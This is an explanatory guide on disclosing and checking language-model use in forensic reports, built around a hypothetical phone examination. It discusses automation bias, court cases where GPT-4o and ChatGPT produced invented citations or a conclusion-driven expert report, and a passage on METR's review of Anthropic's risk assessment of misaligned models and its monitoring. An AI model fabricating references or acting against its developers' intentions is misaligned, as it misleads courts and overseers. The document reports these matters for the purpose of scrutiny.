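Suppose Osei forgets to add the hour and lists M-415, but Hale leaves it out. After they correct the error, the file should keep both original lists and the reason for the change, or a reader will think the examiners agreed from the start. If they can't settle a dispute, a third person can decide without knowing who gave which answer, much as Das and colleagues did with their disputed labels.

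### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

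In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues slipped altered lists of possible matches from a computer search into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The position of the true match affected how often examiners missed it, and they made more false identifications near the top of the list. If a model ranks Reed's messages by relevance, Hale may read the last ones less carefully.

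There is less evidence on whether reviewers open citations. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, US users clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Most of those users had little at stake, but editors and reviewers also let through most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues followed to publication.

A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in practice drafts. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20, the catch rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%. Software can log which cited rows a reviewer opened before approving a claim. The log doesn't prove that the reviewer read those rows properly, but an unopened row is a clear warning that the claim may not have been fully checked.

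### Whether model drafts save time

Michelet and Breitinger (2024), in *ChatGPT, Llama, can you write my report?*, looked for the typical structure of a forensic report and then had models write its parts for a case study. They concluded that models could help practitioners who thoroughly proofread and corrected the text, but could not replace them. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in Das and colleagues' study still wrote many unsupported claims, so practitioners still need to correct the text.

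A draft saves time only if

*P* + *n* × *c* + *e* × *f* < *W*

Here *P* is the time spent prompting, *n* is the number of claims, *c* is the time to check one, *e* is the number of bad claims, *f* is the time to fix one and *W* is the time to write the report without a model. Gemini's report on Das and colleagues' public phone had 203 claims, 47 of them unsupported, contradicted or overstated. Checking all 203 would take about 4.1 hours at 73 seconds each, the time Rashkin and colleagues' reviewers took per short answer. If each correction took three minutes, the total would be about 6.5 hours, excluding prompting. A report written without a model also needs checking, but its author has already opened the evidence.

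Das and colleagues did not measure their reviewers' effort. The best evidence on whether AI drafting saves time comes from police reports. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, and found no significant effect on how long reports took. Newer software may save time, but a laboratory should time its own examiners' work, including corrections, before assuming so.

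### What the report should state

Hale should report which parts a model produced, along with the model's version and settings, the validation results, the variation between runs, the share of claims someone checked and the limits of the finding. The main entry for Reed's phone might read as follows. S-4 and S-5 are settings records, like S-3, that show how the call log stores times and which time zone the phone was in.

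> On 14 March 2025, Reed's phone received a 95-second call at 18:32 and the message "Ten minutes away" at 19:05, both in Reed's local time. Both came from a number saved in the phone as "Novak" (K-88, M-412, C-23; times converted using S-3, S-4 and S-5). These records do not show who made the call or wrote the message. A language model on a laboratory computer (weight file SHA-256 e52a…, temperature 0, run R-7) selected the call and the message and drafted the first two sentences. D. Hale checked every claim in this entry against the cited items. K. Osei examined the extraction without seeing the model's answer. Osei's first list also included M-415, because Osei had left its time in UTC; both examiners now exclude it. The model gave the same list in 20 of 20 runs with new seeds at temperature 0.7, and in 16 of 20 runs at temperature 0 with the question reworded. In tests on 500 invented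 phones, the system missed 12 of 200 contacts and wrongly listed 6 of 300 near misses, five of them within an hour of midnight. The laboratory does not rely on the system to rule out other contact, and this report gives no opinion on whether there was any.

"Selected" and "drafted" are more useful than "with AI assistance", which could cover anything from spell-checking to the whole analysis. The counts let a reader recalculate the rates. The false-positive rate of 2% describes the system before anyone checked its answer. Hale and Osei have both opened K-88, so the rate is not the probability that the call is false.

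For the rest of the report, Hale would add that reviewers read all 200 claims the checking software flagged and 150 of the 1,800 it passed, and that three of those 150 were wrong.

Das and colleagues' disclosure is a fairly good example for a research paper to follow. It names ChatGPT and Grammarly, identifies the sections ChatGPT helped to revise, and states that neither tool generated data, assigned final labels or computed results. But it leaves out the version of ChatGPT, an omission that would matter more if ChatGPT had analysed evidence.

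### The invented references in *Kohls v. Ellison*

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota heard a challenge to a state law against election deepfakes. The state's attorney general had submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and an expert on AI and misinformation. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which he made under penalty of perjury. It cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

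Hancock normally used software to check references in academic articles but had not done so this time. Looking up each title would have exposed the two invented articles, and comparing the listed authors with a library record would have caught the third error.

Hancock stood by the claims themselves, and the attorney general asked to file a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not fault Hancock for using AI, but she excluded the declaration because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility. She suggested that lawyers may now need to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

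Courts do not always exclude an expert for citing non-existent sources generated by AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling in which the court suggested costs and cross-examination instead, because the expert's opinions otherwise came from a reliable method. An appeal became moot when the district judge granted summary judgment.

### The Watson Grinding trial

In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Residents whose homes the explosion damaged sued 3M, alleging that the company had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth, who received $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

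Before the trial, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while someone gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* quotes a request for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". Autenrieth had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs claimed ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

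3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called Autenrieth to the stand to explain the use of AI. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. The verdict alone can't show how much the ChatGPT logs influenced the jury.

A citation check might have missed the main problem, which was that the prompt already contained the conclusion. 3M's lawyers could have found this problem by asking about AI use and reading the logs before they served the report. A second engineer working only from the physical evidence and maintenance records could also have tested the conclusion. Hale asked the model whether the rows showed contact between Reed and Novak. If Hale had asked it to show that the two men met, the answer would have been much weaker evidence.

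### What to give the other side

In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) to disclose the GPT-4o prompts that an expert witness's research assistant had used to filter documents. CLF relied on the expert, Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in a lawsuit over a Shell fuel terminal in Connecticut. According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), this was apparently the first such order from a federal court. The judge rejected all three of CLF's objections, including an argument that prompts fall outside the scope of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

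CLF told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF argued the order demanded material that did not exist. The district judge upheld the order in November 2026. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a second reason the judge gave, that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions. Federal civil rules require an expert's report to include that basis. CLF has until 18 December to comply. It would have had the prompts to hand over if a log had saved each one as the assistant sent it.

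Reed's case is criminal, so other rules apply, but federal prosecutors must also disclose the bases for an expert's opinions when the defence asks. They must hand over material evidence that favours the accused as well, which could include a run in which the model found no contact. Hale should prepare the following for the defence:

| Material | What the defence can do with it |
|---|---|
| Phone extraction, parser output and their hashes | Repeat the examination from the start |
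| All run records, including failed runs, and the independently held final hash | Look for discarded answers and later edits |
| Saved queries, scripts and software versions | Rerun the searches and time conversions |
| Model weights, or the exact version and terms of a hosted service | Repeat the runs or ask for access |
| Validation cases, acceptance criteria and results | Judge whether the tests resemble Reed's phone |
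| Claim labels and both examiners' original lists | See what the reviewers changed |
| A list of anything withheld | Challenge the reason for withholding it |

### Privacy, privilege and trade secrets

A full extraction contains messages from people who have nothing to do with the case. Giving the defence only the four relevant rows would protect those people, but nobody could check whether the model had missed a contact. A protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it, is usually better than removing the material.

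The same concern affects the choice of model. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that a court barred the use of open-loop AI tools for all discovery material in one case, to prevent permanent exposure of the data. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells AI tools for legal work. Under a similar order, a local model would be the safest choice for Hale.

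Lawyer-client privilege raises two problems. Reed's phone may hold messages to a lawyer, so someone outside the prosecution team should remove them before Hale or the model reads anything. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy. Minerva26 describes recent rulings on parties' own AI conversations as depending on who used the tool and why. Federal civil rules protect an expert's drafts and most communications with the lawyer who hired them, but the Connecticut ruling makes it risky to assume that this protection covers prompts. Lawyers should therefore keep their own questions out of the examiner's system.

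Trade secrets are harder to work around when they cover the evidence for a finding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

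Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers got METR's full judgement but could not inspect some of the examples behind it.

In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full text because it could help competitors, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

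Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. METR's table partly addresses this problem by showing readers where they have to trust the reviewer. Hale could use the same format for anything a software vendor insists on keeping secret, such as a hidden system prompt, and note which findings depend on it.

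A criminal court should expect more than a table, because Reed could go to prison based on the finding. The judge can let a defence expert inspect the secret material under a protective order. If the vendor still refuses to share that material, Hale should leave out any finding that depends on it and report only what both sides can verify from the rows.
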